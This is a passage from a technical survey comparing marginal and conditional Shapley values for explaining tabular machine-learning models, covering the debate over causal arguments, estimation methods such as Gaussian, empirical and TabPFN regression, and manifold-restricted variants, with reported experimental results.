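$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\Delta(A, \emptyset) + \tfrac23\Delta(A, B), \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13\Delta(B, \emptyset) + \tfrac16\Delta(B, A)$$

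Copying a feature generally changes all the shares, including that of A, the feature that was not copied. But if the model is additive and the features are independent, A adds the same amount in any order and keeps its share. For the model $f(x) = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, the conditional shares are as follows.

| Columns in the table | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.55 | 0.45 | |
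| with a copy of $x_2$ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| with a copy of $x_1$ | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Copying a column that the model ignores reduces the conditional share of $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, from 0.55 to 0.40. The marginal shares remain 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the other columns, as long as the model still reads $x_1$.

Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, two auditors of the same model will get different numbers if only one of them includes C. Adding the shares of the two identical columns doesn't solve the problem, because in the second row of the table they sum to 0.60 instead of the original 0.45. Treating both columns as a single player restores the original shares, but this requires knowing which columns belong together. When features are similar but not identical,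 there may be no obvious way to decide which ones to group.

Another objection also arises from the choice of columns. Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional values fail to add up when two models are summed, which would be a problem for forests. In their example, the feature $y$ gets 22.5 from the first model and 0 from the second, but 13.25 from the sum. However, they explain each separate model using only the feature it contains, and the sum using both. With the same features for all three models, conditional values add up, because conditional averages do.

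Mohseni and colleagues extend the result to $m$ features that each fully reveal the same hidden variable. Their subject is malware detection, where many features come from the same file. If a program's author has compressed it to hide its contents, for example, this affects the byte frequencies, the entropy and the readable text. Suppose the model uses only one of the $m$ features. Whichever arrives first reveals the hidden variable, and the rest add nothing. Each feature has a probability of $1/m$ of arriving first, so

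$$\phi_j = \frac{f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}f(X)}{m} \quad \text{for every } j$$

With ten such features, the one that the model uses gets a tenth of the credit, and the nine it ignores share the rest.

They also paired each of 20 features in EMBER-2018, a public malware dataset, with an exact copy. In a model built with LightGBM, a boosting library, the original features lost 49.5% of their credit, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. This is weaker support than it seems, because Mohseni and colleagues describe the detector as fixed but explain the results by how its trees split on identical columns. That explanation works only if the copies were in the training data, in which case the model may really use them and its marginal values could shift as well.

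The loss also didn't grow with the number of copies the way the formula predicts. It averaged 44.6% as they added up to 100 copies, which they attribute to the trees using few of the copies. With XGBoost, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit, while others occasionally gained credit. The proof doesn't depend on this experiment, which doesn't show how large the effect is for conditional values in practice.

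### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values by distinguishing the real features of a person or object from the numbers that a program receives. Height and weight are related in people, but a programmer can enter any height with any weight. The program's output depends only on what the programmer enters, so we can measure the effect of an input without knowing how the real features influence one another.

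They express this with Judea Pearl's *do-operator*, where $do(X_S = x_S^*)$ means setting the variables in $S$ to these values, as opposed to observing that they have them. Setting some inputs leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S^*)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S^*, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. In the view of Janzing and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined the wrong quantity and then calculated the right one as an approximation to it. They therefore consider it a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately, as Aas and colleagues had done.

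Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds an argument against conditioning. Suppose there are two features and the cause always joins the coalition first, an ordering that causal and asymmetric Shapley values can use. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and 0.1 and 0.9 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. The conditional shares, 0.55 and 0.45, are the averages of these. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once, and calls the approach fundamentally flawed.

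The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on reading the shares as causal effects. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ should expect a prediction of 0.9, whatever causes the correlation. A conditional value function is this expectation, so it requires no causal assumption. But it would be wrong to say that changing $x_2$ would change the prediction.

Experiments can't settle this disagreement, because each side has tested its method against its own definition of the truth. Janzing and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on simulated normal data and another 1,000 on smartphone sensor data, all with linear models. They defined a feature's correct share as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Because that is the formula for marginal values of a linear model, conditional values were bound to look wrong. Aas and colleagues took conditional values as the true ones, which guaranteed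 errors in marginal values when features were dependent, and their warning about linear models is true only under that definition.

### Limits of the causal argument

The causal argument shows that a programmer can set the inputs independently and that the marginal value function correctly describes the result, but not that the model has learned anything about those inputs. The inputs do cause the predicted risk for a person who is two metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, even if that prediction comes entirely from extrapolation. In the spline example, the marginal explanations conflicted, although each was causally correct for its own formula.

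Whether such effects matter depends on why someone wants the explanation. An engineer may want to know what happens when a broken sensor sends a reading that doesn't fit the others, and hybrid inputs are a realistic test of that. A patient who asks why their predicted risk is high has less use for an average that includes people who can't exist. The patient may also want to know what would happen if they lost weight, which would change their blood pressure too. They can't learn this from marginal values, because Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave aside how the real features affect one another.

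Rozenfeld accepts that extrapolation is a problem for marginal values but calls it a practical one that can often be at least partly fixed. This is plausible for rare combinations of feature values, because the model would learn about them from more data, but impossible combinations have no correct prediction to learn.

The argument also doesn't settle what values the remaining inputs should take. Merrick and Taly show that a marginal Shapley explanation is an average of many comparisons, each between the explained instance and one background row. The choice of background rows therefore determines what the instance is compared with. Suppose the moving company's model recommends men who lift well and nobody else. It treats the two features identically, and both are 1 for a man who lifts well. With all applicants as background, his marginal shares are still 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting,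 because most applicants are men and only half lift well. If the only background row is a woman who doesn't lift well, the shares are 0.5 each. So marginal values also depend on the data, although they are always zero for a feature the model doesn't use.

### The case for conditioning

Defenders of conditional values want $v(S)$ to be the model output someone should expect after learning only some of a person's features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports the argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is a good reason to prefer it for that purpose, but it doesn't count against Janzing and colleagues, who want $v(S)$ to describe the result of setting inputs.

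A second argument against marginal values, made by Jullum and colleagues, is that a model's output for implausible combinations of feature values has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses only conditional values on the ground that marginal ones overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistical structure. This objection still applies if the causal argument is correct, because that argument concerns only what the algebra does.

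Frye and colleagues argue that it is an advantage for conditional Shapley values to credit features the model doesn't use. If the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace sex in the model's formula with a calculation from those features. The new model makes the same predictions, is just as biased, and has the same conditional shares, but the marginal share of sex is zero.

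They tested a version of this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its global marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional explanations of the two models were similar.

However, the conditional share can't show whether a model is using other features as a substitute for sex. By the formula for an unused feature, it can be nonzero just because average predictions differ between men and women, and an auditor can compare those averages directly, without Shapley values. The conditional version can also make a direct bias look smaller by spreading credit to features that have no effect. In the example of the model that recommends every man, it gives half of the credit to lifting.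 The marginal version can instead miss a bias that works through other features.

Frye and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted probability of a class equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$, its conditional average over the missing features is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the best prediction possible from the known features alone. Conditional values then credit a feature for helping to predict the outcome, whether or not the model uses it.

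They checked this on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether someone had taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional global values of the original forest. This agreement depends on having a good model, because the conditional values of a poor model describe its mistaken predictions and may provide little information about the outcome.

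### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. They recommend marginal values for explanations that should be "true to the model" and conditional values for those that should be "true to the data". They support each recommendation with one real dataset.

In the first experiment, a logistic regression predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features once by marginal and once by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, so it gave better guidance on how to change the model's decision.

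This result was almost guaranteed because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal share is exactly the change that results from setting it to its average. The test itself also creates hybrid inputs, since it changes one feature while the others stay the same. This causes no visible trouble here because the model extrapolates linearly. In a similar test on a forest or a neural network, an explanation could score well by finding changes that work only at unrealistic inputs. Real applicants may also be unable to change one feature without changing others.

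The second dataset contained the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They fitted a lasso regression and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, so a relevant gene that the model dropped gets a marginal Shapley value of zero.

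In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated features, and computed its marginal values. These values spread the credit among correlated genes without conditioning. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore be able to change the model instead of the value function.

Chen and colleagues also give a real example of conditional Shapley values crediting a feature the model does not use. They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index, which was not an input, to the list of features to be explained, the conditional values gave it credit and reduced the importance of the other features. They suggest that this could help detect a model that depends indirectly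 on a sensitive feature its developers left out, but acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also do this.

The distinction between model and data explains much of the disagreement, but it leaves out people who want to know how a particular model uses its features on inputs that really occur. Marginal values can reflect the model's behaviour on other inputs, and conditional values can credit features that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most applications. That is reasonable if the model's outputs for hybrid inputs are reliable, but their linear examples don't test this.

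Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version requires a model of how all the features are related and a decision about which features to include, while the marginal version depends on the model's predictions for inputs outside its training distribution. They regard both problems as serious and recommend Shapley values only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

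### Current advice and what users find clear

Papers published in 2026 still disagree about which version should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and doesn't consider the marginal one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal TreeSHAP values by default for tabular data, and also discussing conditional values when a correlation is structural and meaningful, such as when one column is a function of another. They describe the debate as ongoing.

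Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report such explanations. The items include the value function and the known failure modes that apply. They consider a Shapley value underdetermined if it is reported without its value function. This advice is sensible whichever side is right, although the checklist is not an agreed standard.

Their example of a completed checklist describes a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It includes a warning that marginal values understate the joint effect of these features. This warning is too specific, because extrapolation can make a share either too large or too small, as the housing and spline examples showed. A report would be more useful if it showed how far the hybrids lie from the data and what the model predicts for them.

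The people who read the explanations may care about other things. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto compared eight versions of Shapley values. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Each case came with a risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. Participants decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. They didn't know which version they were seeing.

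The table shows odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation, and for clarity it means better odds than with the average explanation.

| Version | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, missing features drawn together | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, missing features drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

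Only two of these nine results are statistically significant: the effect of separate drawing on clarity and the effect of conditional values on confidence. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, so conditional explanations made people more confident without making them right more often. The researchers see a risk that people will trust automated advice too much.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to conditional values. For speed, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The network for conditional values picked the same top feature as a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the ordinary marginal version, so some of what participants saw as conditional explanations may have been approximation error. The study also didn't measure whether explanations described the model correctly, so a high clarity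 rating is not evidence that extrapolation is harmless.

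## Estimating conditional Shapley values from data

Conditional Shapley values depend on the average prediction for cases that share the known features of the explained instance. A dataset rarely contains enough such cases, so software has to estimate these averages, and errors in the estimates affect the explanation.

### Too many distributions and too few rows

With $d$ features, $2^d - 2$ coalitions have some features known and others missing, and each needs its own conditional distribution. Aas and colleagues give the example of a mortgage model with 28 features, which would require about 268 million of these distributions. Marginal sampling avoids this because the same background rows can be used for every coalition.

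Picking out the training rows that match the known features works only for very small coalitions. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 rows of standard normal features with pairwise correlations of 0.5, and the instance being explained is at the centre. About 159 rows lie within 0.1 of its value on one given feature, about 15 on two, and only one or two on three. An unusual instance has even fewer matches.

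Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions. According to Jullum and colleagues, sampling coalitions in complementary pairs and correcting their weights matches the standard version's accuracy with 5% to 50% as many coalitions. Their package, shapr, can also treat a group of features as a single player. The 28 mortgage features come from six account histories, so grouping them by history would leave only 64 coalitions, but each group would get only one Shapley value. Neither sampling nor grouping makes the remaining conditional distributions easier to estimate.

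Jullum and colleagues divide the estimators into two kinds. *Monte Carlo* methods generate $K$ sets of values for the missing features, join each set to the known features and average the model's outputs:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S^*, x_R^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the set of missing features, and $x_R^{(k)}$ is a draw from their estimated distribution given $x_S^*$. By default, shapr makes 1,000 draws per coalition, so explaining one prediction with ten features can take about a million model runs.

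*Regression* methods estimate the conditional expectation without estimating the distribution. They compute the model's predictions for the training rows, then train a second model, $g_S$, to reproduce them from the known features alone. This works because, among all functions of the known features, the conditional expectation predicts $f(x)$ with the smallest mean squared error. The estimate of $v(S)$ is $g_S(x_S^*)$.

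Monte Carlo methods still run the original model on hybrid inputs, which are realistic only if the estimated distribution is accurate. Regression methods run the original model only on real rows, so its behaviour on other inputs cannot affect the explanation, but they rely on the second model being accurate.

### Gaussian and copula methods

The simplest Monte Carlo method proposed by Aas and colleagues assumes that the features are jointly normal. The software estimates their means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training data. Given the known features, the missing ones are then also normal, with mean and covariance

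$$\mu_{R|S} = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S^* - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{R|S} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}$$

The subscripts select the parts of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that belong to the known or missing features. Suppose heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10, weights average 70 kg with a standard deviation of 12, and their correlation is 0.5. For a person two metres tall, the method draws weights with a mean of 88 kg and a standard deviation of 10.4. A weight of 30 kg is then 5.6 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 3.3 under marginal sampling.

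This method is fast because one estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ works for all coalitions, but a covariance matrix captures only linear dependence. In the earlier example with $X_3 = X_1X_2$, all the covariances are zero. The Gaussian method would therefore draw $X_3$ independently of the other two features and create the same kinds of impossible inputs as marginal sampling.

The *Gaussian copula* method allows features that are not normally distributed. It converts each value to its rank in the training data, and the rank to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. It then draws the missing features on this scale with the formulas above and converts them back. The drawn values keep the skewness of the original features and stay within their observed ranges. The method still assumes Gaussian dependence, so it misses the product relationship too.

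### Using similar training rows

The *empirical* method of Aas and colleagues takes the missing values from training rows that resemble the explained instance. It measures the distance to row $i$ on the known features only:

$$D_S(x^*, x^i) = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S^* - x_S^i)^\top \Sigma_{SS}^{-1} (x_S^* - x_S^i)}{|S|}}$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance scaled by the number of known features. The row gets the weight $\exp(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the *bandwidth*. The software fills in the missing features with values from the highest-weighted rows and takes a weighted average of the model's outputs. It uses only enough rows to cover most of the total weight, such as 90%.

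With a bandwidth of 0.1, a row at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61 and a row at distance 0.3 has 0.01. A smaller bandwidth makes the estimate noisier because fewer rows carry much weight, while a larger one gives more weight to rows that match the known features less closely. As the bandwidth grows without limit, the weights become equal and the method approaches ordinary Kernel SHAP. Aas and colleagues chose the bandwidth with a version of Akaike's information criterion, which balances fit against flexibility. Because this is slow, they also tried a fixed value of 0.1.

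The empirical method works well when few features are known, but good matches are rare when many are known. Aas and colleagues therefore also tested a combination that uses the empirical method when up to three features are known and the Gaussian or copula method when more are known.

Conditional inference trees can also handle categorical features. For each coalition, shapr grows a tree that predicts all the missing features from the known ones, using significance tests to choose the splits. It then finds the leaf containing the explained instance and draws the missing values from the training rows in that leaf. Values from the same row are consistent with one another, but they may not be consistent with the known features if the leaf is large. The number of trees also doubles with each added feature.

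### One network for all coalitions

Frye and colleagues proposed two methods that avoid a separate model for each coalition. Their generative method trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can generate new data, to fill in randomly hidden sets of features. The trained network can then draw missing values for any coalition. The package shapr includes a similar network called vaeac.

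Their supervised method also hides randomly chosen features, but trains a network to predict the original model's output instead of the hidden values. This makes it a regression method. Jullum and colleagues call such a model a *surrogate*. In shapr, the surrogate has $2d$ inputs, half for the feature values and half to indicate which features are known. *Separate regression* instead trains one model per coalition.

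The generative network is trained only on the data, so it can be reused to explain other models with the same features, whereas a surrogate has to be retrained for each model. With separate regression, each regression model can be tailored to one coalition, but ten features then require 1,022 regression models.

### What path-dependent TreeSHAP misses

At a split on a missing feature, path-dependent TreeSHAP weights each branch by the number of training rows that went down it. Which rows reach the split depends only on the splits above it, so a known feature can affect the weights only if the tree has already split on that feature.

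Suppose two binary features are each 1 in half of the rows and agree in 90% of them. The model returns 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the true conditional expectation is 0.9. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first gives this value, because 90% of the rows in that branch have $x_1 = 1$. A tree that splits on $x_1$ first gives 0.5, the marginal value, because it uses the counts for the whole dataset.

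The table shows the resulting Shapley values for the instance $(1, 1)$.

| Method | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional or marginal | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_1$ first | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_2$ first | 0.075 | 0.475 |

Both trees compute the same function, which treats the two features identically, but the order of the splits determines which feature gets most of the credit. An ensemble that contains both kinds of tree may average out some of this difference.

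### Simulations with known conditional values

Aas and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data with three or ten features. In each of ten batches, they trained a model on 2,000 rows and explained 100 predictions. They measured error as the mean absolute difference from the true conditional Shapley values. The comparison with path-dependent TreeSHAP is more informative than that with Kernel SHAP, because path-dependent TreeSHAP is also meant to estimate conditional Shapley values.

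The tests with three features used a linear regression and an XGBoost model, which learned a sum of step functions. The features were normally distributed with correlations from 0 to 0.98, skewed with heavy tails, or drawn from two clusters. With normal features and the linear model, all the new methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally best for normal features, and the empirical method was best for clustered features, especially when the clusters were far apart. TreeSHAP was only slightly more accurate than Kernel SHAP for normal and skewed features, and less accurate for clustered ones.

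The largest differences between methods are clearest in a test with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and an XGBoost model.

| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Empirical for up to three known features, then copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical for up to three known features, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

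The best combination had 83% less error than Kernel SHAP, while TreeSHAP had nearly the same error as Kernel SHAP. The Gaussian method was more accurate than the copula method even though the features were far from normally distributed, so matching each feature's distribution more closely does not guarantee better Shapley values.

For the mortgage model, the combined method agreed closely with Kernel SHAP on two features that were almost independent of the others, but the two methods gave very different results for the maximum checking account balance, which depended strongly on many other features. This is consistent with the simulations, but it doesn't show which explanation was more accurate because the true Shapley values were unknown.

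### Comparing estimators on real data

Without the true values, researchers can compare estimators with a score proposed by Frye and colleagues. It averages the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated value of each coalition, over all $N$ test instances and $C$ coalitions:

$$\text{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x^i) - \hat v(S, x^i)\bigr)^2$$

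Even a perfect estimator has a score above zero if the missing features affect the prediction. Jullum and colleagues point out that because the lowest possible score is unknown, the score can be used to rank methods but can't measure how close they are to the truth. They add that errors in coalition values may cancel out in the Shapley formula.

The score also gives every coalition equal weight, unlike the Shapley formula. With ten features, coalitions of one or nine known features make up 2% of those to be estimated but have 39% of the weight in Kernel SHAP's regression. An estimator could therefore score well despite large errors on the coalitions with the most weight. In simulations by Olsen and colleagues, though, methods with better scores tended to have more accurate Shapley values.

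*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses this score to test TabPFN, which makes separate regression with a large neural network practical because it needs no retraining for each coalition. For each coalition, TabPFN receives the known columns and the original model's predictions for the training rows, then estimates the prediction for the explained instance.

The table compares the best version of TabPFN with marginal sampling and the best other estimator on five real datasets. Lower scores are better, but scores can only be compared within a row.

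| Dataset | Features | Model explained | Marginal sampling | TabPFN | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | smooth regression | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.169 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | smooth regression | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.180 |
| Diabetes | 10 | linear | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine | 11 | random forest | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Adult (census) | 14 | boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

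TabPFN had the best score on the first three datasets, although the margins were small. On the abalone data with all features, it took about four minutes, while vaeac, the best earlier method, took roughly 12 hours. On the census data, TabPFN took three days and tree-based regression took 35 days. These times are not directly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods ran on ordinary processors.

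The study concludes that where TabPFN isn't the best method, it is only marginally worse. This fits the census data but not the wine data, where TabPFN improved on marginal sampling by only about a fifth as much as a random forest did. The original model for the wine data was also a random forest, so these results support the earlier advice in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* to choose a second model that resembles the original.

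TabPFN also did well in a simulation with eight normally distributed features and a smooth model with interactions. The Gaussian-type methods were the most accurate there because their assumptions held, but they did notably worse when the features were skewed. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods. Using one prediction per case instead of averaging eight cut its total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

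TabPFN was less successful as a single surrogate. It can handle missing values, but it did poorly when the software gave it the full training data and marked whole columns as missing only for the instance to be explained. Results improved when the training rows also had missing columns, but separate regression was still generally better.

### Faster linear regressions

In *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, Aanes (2026) makes separate regression faster by using a linear model for every coalition. All these regressions can reuse the same matrix of feature products. The exact version of the method solves their equations together as one large system whose coefficients are mostly zero.

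On life-expectancy data with 16 features, this took 1.1 minutes for all 65,536 coalitions, compared with 131 minutes for the equivalent method in shapr. But estimating every coalition isn't always worthwhile. With 21 simulated features, the new method fitted about 2.1 million regressions in 2.2 minutes, while shapr produced very similar Shapley values in 6.5 seconds by sampling 200 coalitions. With more than about 21 features, the new method ran out of memory on a computer with 64 GB.

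Aanes explained only linear models and judged accuracy by how closely the estimators agreed with each other, without comparing them with true values. If the original model is linear and the features are jointly normal, the conditional expectation is also linear, so linear regression has the right form, but in other cases it may not. In the comparison on five datasets, separate linear regressions scored 1.684 on the first abalone dataset, where TabPFN scored 1.135 (lower is better). On the wine and census data they scored 0.146 and 0.043, slightly worse than ignoring the dependence between features.

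### Disagreement between repeated runs

Explanations can also change from run to run because the software draws random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times with the same trained model, using a new sample of 100 background rows each time. For a transformer network that predicted loan delinquency, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. Choosing more representative background rows reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the feature with the highest average importance ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

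These percentages are for marginal Shapley values. Many conditional estimators also use random draws, and some train networks from random starting weights. Their results can therefore vary too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Consistent results can be inaccurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with representative points from a clustering algorithm, the explanations varied much less. But for a decision tree trained on the loan data, the top three features differed from those found with the full training data by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. A conditional estimator can also be consistently wrong. With enough draws, the Gaussian method gives almost the same answer every time, even if the features are far from normal.

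The package shapr reports a standard deviation for each Shapley value, but this measures only the uncertainty from sampling coalitions. It can be small even when the estimated conditional distributions are inaccurate. Separately, Gnasso notes that shapr does not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for a feature's global importance.

### Rare instances and inaccurate surrogates

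Conditional estimators have to extrapolate when the explained instance is rare. Suppose the empirical method explains a prediction for a person 200 centimetres tall, and the next tallest people in the data are 192 and 191 centimetres. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the bandwidth is 0.1, conditioning on height alone gives the 192-centimetre person about 5,000 times the weight of the 191-centimetre person. The estimate then depends almost entirely on one person's data.

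The Gaussian method instead extends a straight line. In the earlier spline example, $X_2$ is 1 when $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the regression model is $f(X) = X_1 + 2X_1X_2$. The table shows the value of the coalition in which only $X_1$ is known.

| Known value | True conditional | Gaussian estimate | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = -1$ | −1.00 | −1.20 | −2.00 |
| $X_1 = -3$ | −3.00 | 1.18 | −6.00 |

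At −1, the Gaussian estimate is much closer to the truth than the marginal value. At −3, it is further away and has the wrong sign, because the fitted line gives $X_2$ an expected value of −0.70. The Gaussian method is not meant for binary features, but a strongly curved relationship between continuous features could cause a similar error.

How a regression method extrapolates depends on its second model. But it has to extrapolate only if an instance's known features form an unusual combination, because those features come from a real case. This is an advantage over marginal sampling, which creates unrealistic inputs even for typical instances.

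Even for typical instances, the second model may not describe the original accurately. The original provides only the average prediction and the prediction being explained, while the second model provides the value of every other coalition. If the original is a random forest with abrupt steps and the second model is smooth, the explanation can miss those steps, even though the Shapley values still add up to the right total.

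## Shapley values that avoid unrealistic inputs

Conditional Shapley values require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and they give credit to features that the model ignores. Some researchers have therefore changed the Shapley game in other ways, by discarding unrealistic hybrids, comparing the instance with a narrower group of rows, adding features in a causal order, or adding related features as a group. Some of these methods still make the model extrapolate.

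### Discarding hybrids outside the data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, start from the same hybrid inputs as the marginal version, but average the model's outputs only over the hybrids that fall in a region $Z$ where real data occur:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x^*_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid (x^*_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \in Z\bigr]$$

This method is called ManifoldShap. One way to compute it is to keep drawing replacement values until the hybrid lands in $Z$. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9 and $x_1^* = 2$, about 79% of hybrids fell outside the central ellipse that holds 99% of real rows, so the software would need about five draws for each hybrid it kept.

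The resulting shares lie between the marginal and conditional ones. Suppose again that the model is $f(x) = x_1$, with standard normal features and $x^* = (1, 1)$, and that $Z$ is the 99% ellipse. If the correlation is 0.9 and only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the ellipse allows values of $x_1$ from −0.35 to 2.15. The accepted draws average 0.54, and the unused feature $x_2$ gets half of that, 0.27.

| Version | Share of unused $x_2$, correlation 0.9 | Share of unused $x_2$, correlation 0.99 |
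|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted to the ellipse | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Conditional | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.99, the ellipse is so thin that fixing one feature almost fixes the other, so the restricted version behaves much like the conditional one. Taufiq and colleagues found the same in a simulation and describe it as a potential failure of their method. The compromise therefore helps least when features are strongly dependent, which is also when marginal values extrapolate most.

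The user has to estimate $Z$. One approach is to estimate the density of the data and keep the points where it exceeds a threshold, chosen so that a set share of held-out rows passes. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each row and adds the bumps up, can estimate the density when there are few features. With $n$ rows and $d$ features, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, so halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many rows with two features but 64 times as many with 20. With many features, a variational autoencoder can supply a lower bound on the density. Another approach is to alter randomly chosen features in real rows and train a classifier to tell the altered rows from the real ones.

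### Which properties survive

Additivity still holds under the restriction. Efficiency also holds, but the shares now add up to the prediction minus the average prediction within $Z$. Two features get equal shares if the model, the density and the region all treat them alike.

A feature that the model ignores is sure to get a share of zero only if the region is a box, with a separate allowed range for each feature. But a box includes the hybrid (2, −1) from the earlier example, because each value is within its usual range, so it doesn't exclude the most troublesome hybrids. Taufiq and colleagues defend giving ignored features nonzero shares by pointing out that another model could make the same predictions within $Z$ and still use the feature elsewhere.

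In return, the method guarantees that extrapolation outside $Z$ doesn't affect the coalition values. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, their coalition values also differ by at most $\delta$. Among all averages with this kind of guarantee, the restricted one draws from the distribution closest to the marginal version's.

Conditional values lack this guarantee if $Z$ leaves out even a small part of the real data, because a model's output on that part can be arbitrarily large. This objection is weaker than it sounds because those outputs are still predictions for real cases.

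### Tests of the restricted version

In the main simulation, the outcome was $x_1$, and the two features had a correlation of 0.85. Taufiq and colleagues altered the true function by adding $5x_2$ outside a region containing 99.9% of the data, which left the test error at zero. They explained 500 instances and counted how often the irrelevant $x_2$ got the larger share of the attribution.

| Version | Original function | Altered function |
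|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| Restricted | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | over 30% | more than the restricted version |

Under the guarantee, the restricted shares would not have changed if the explanations had used exactly the region that defined the alteration. The rise from 4% to 10% therefore probably comes from a mismatch between the regions or approximation error.

But a rough estimate of the region may be enough. In a similar test with 50 features, $x_1$ ranked first for 81% of instances with the true density and 78% to 80% with estimated densities, even though the estimates varied widely in quality.

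They also tested the method against deliberate deception, using a technique from Slack and colleagues. The data described 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The model used only race for realistic inputs and two invented columns for inputs outside the data. Each invented column was 1 for about 90% of African American defendants and 0 for everyone else. In both marginal and conditional explanations, an invented column ranked first more often than race did. In the restricted explanations, race ranked first for most defendants, and an invented column ranked first for none.

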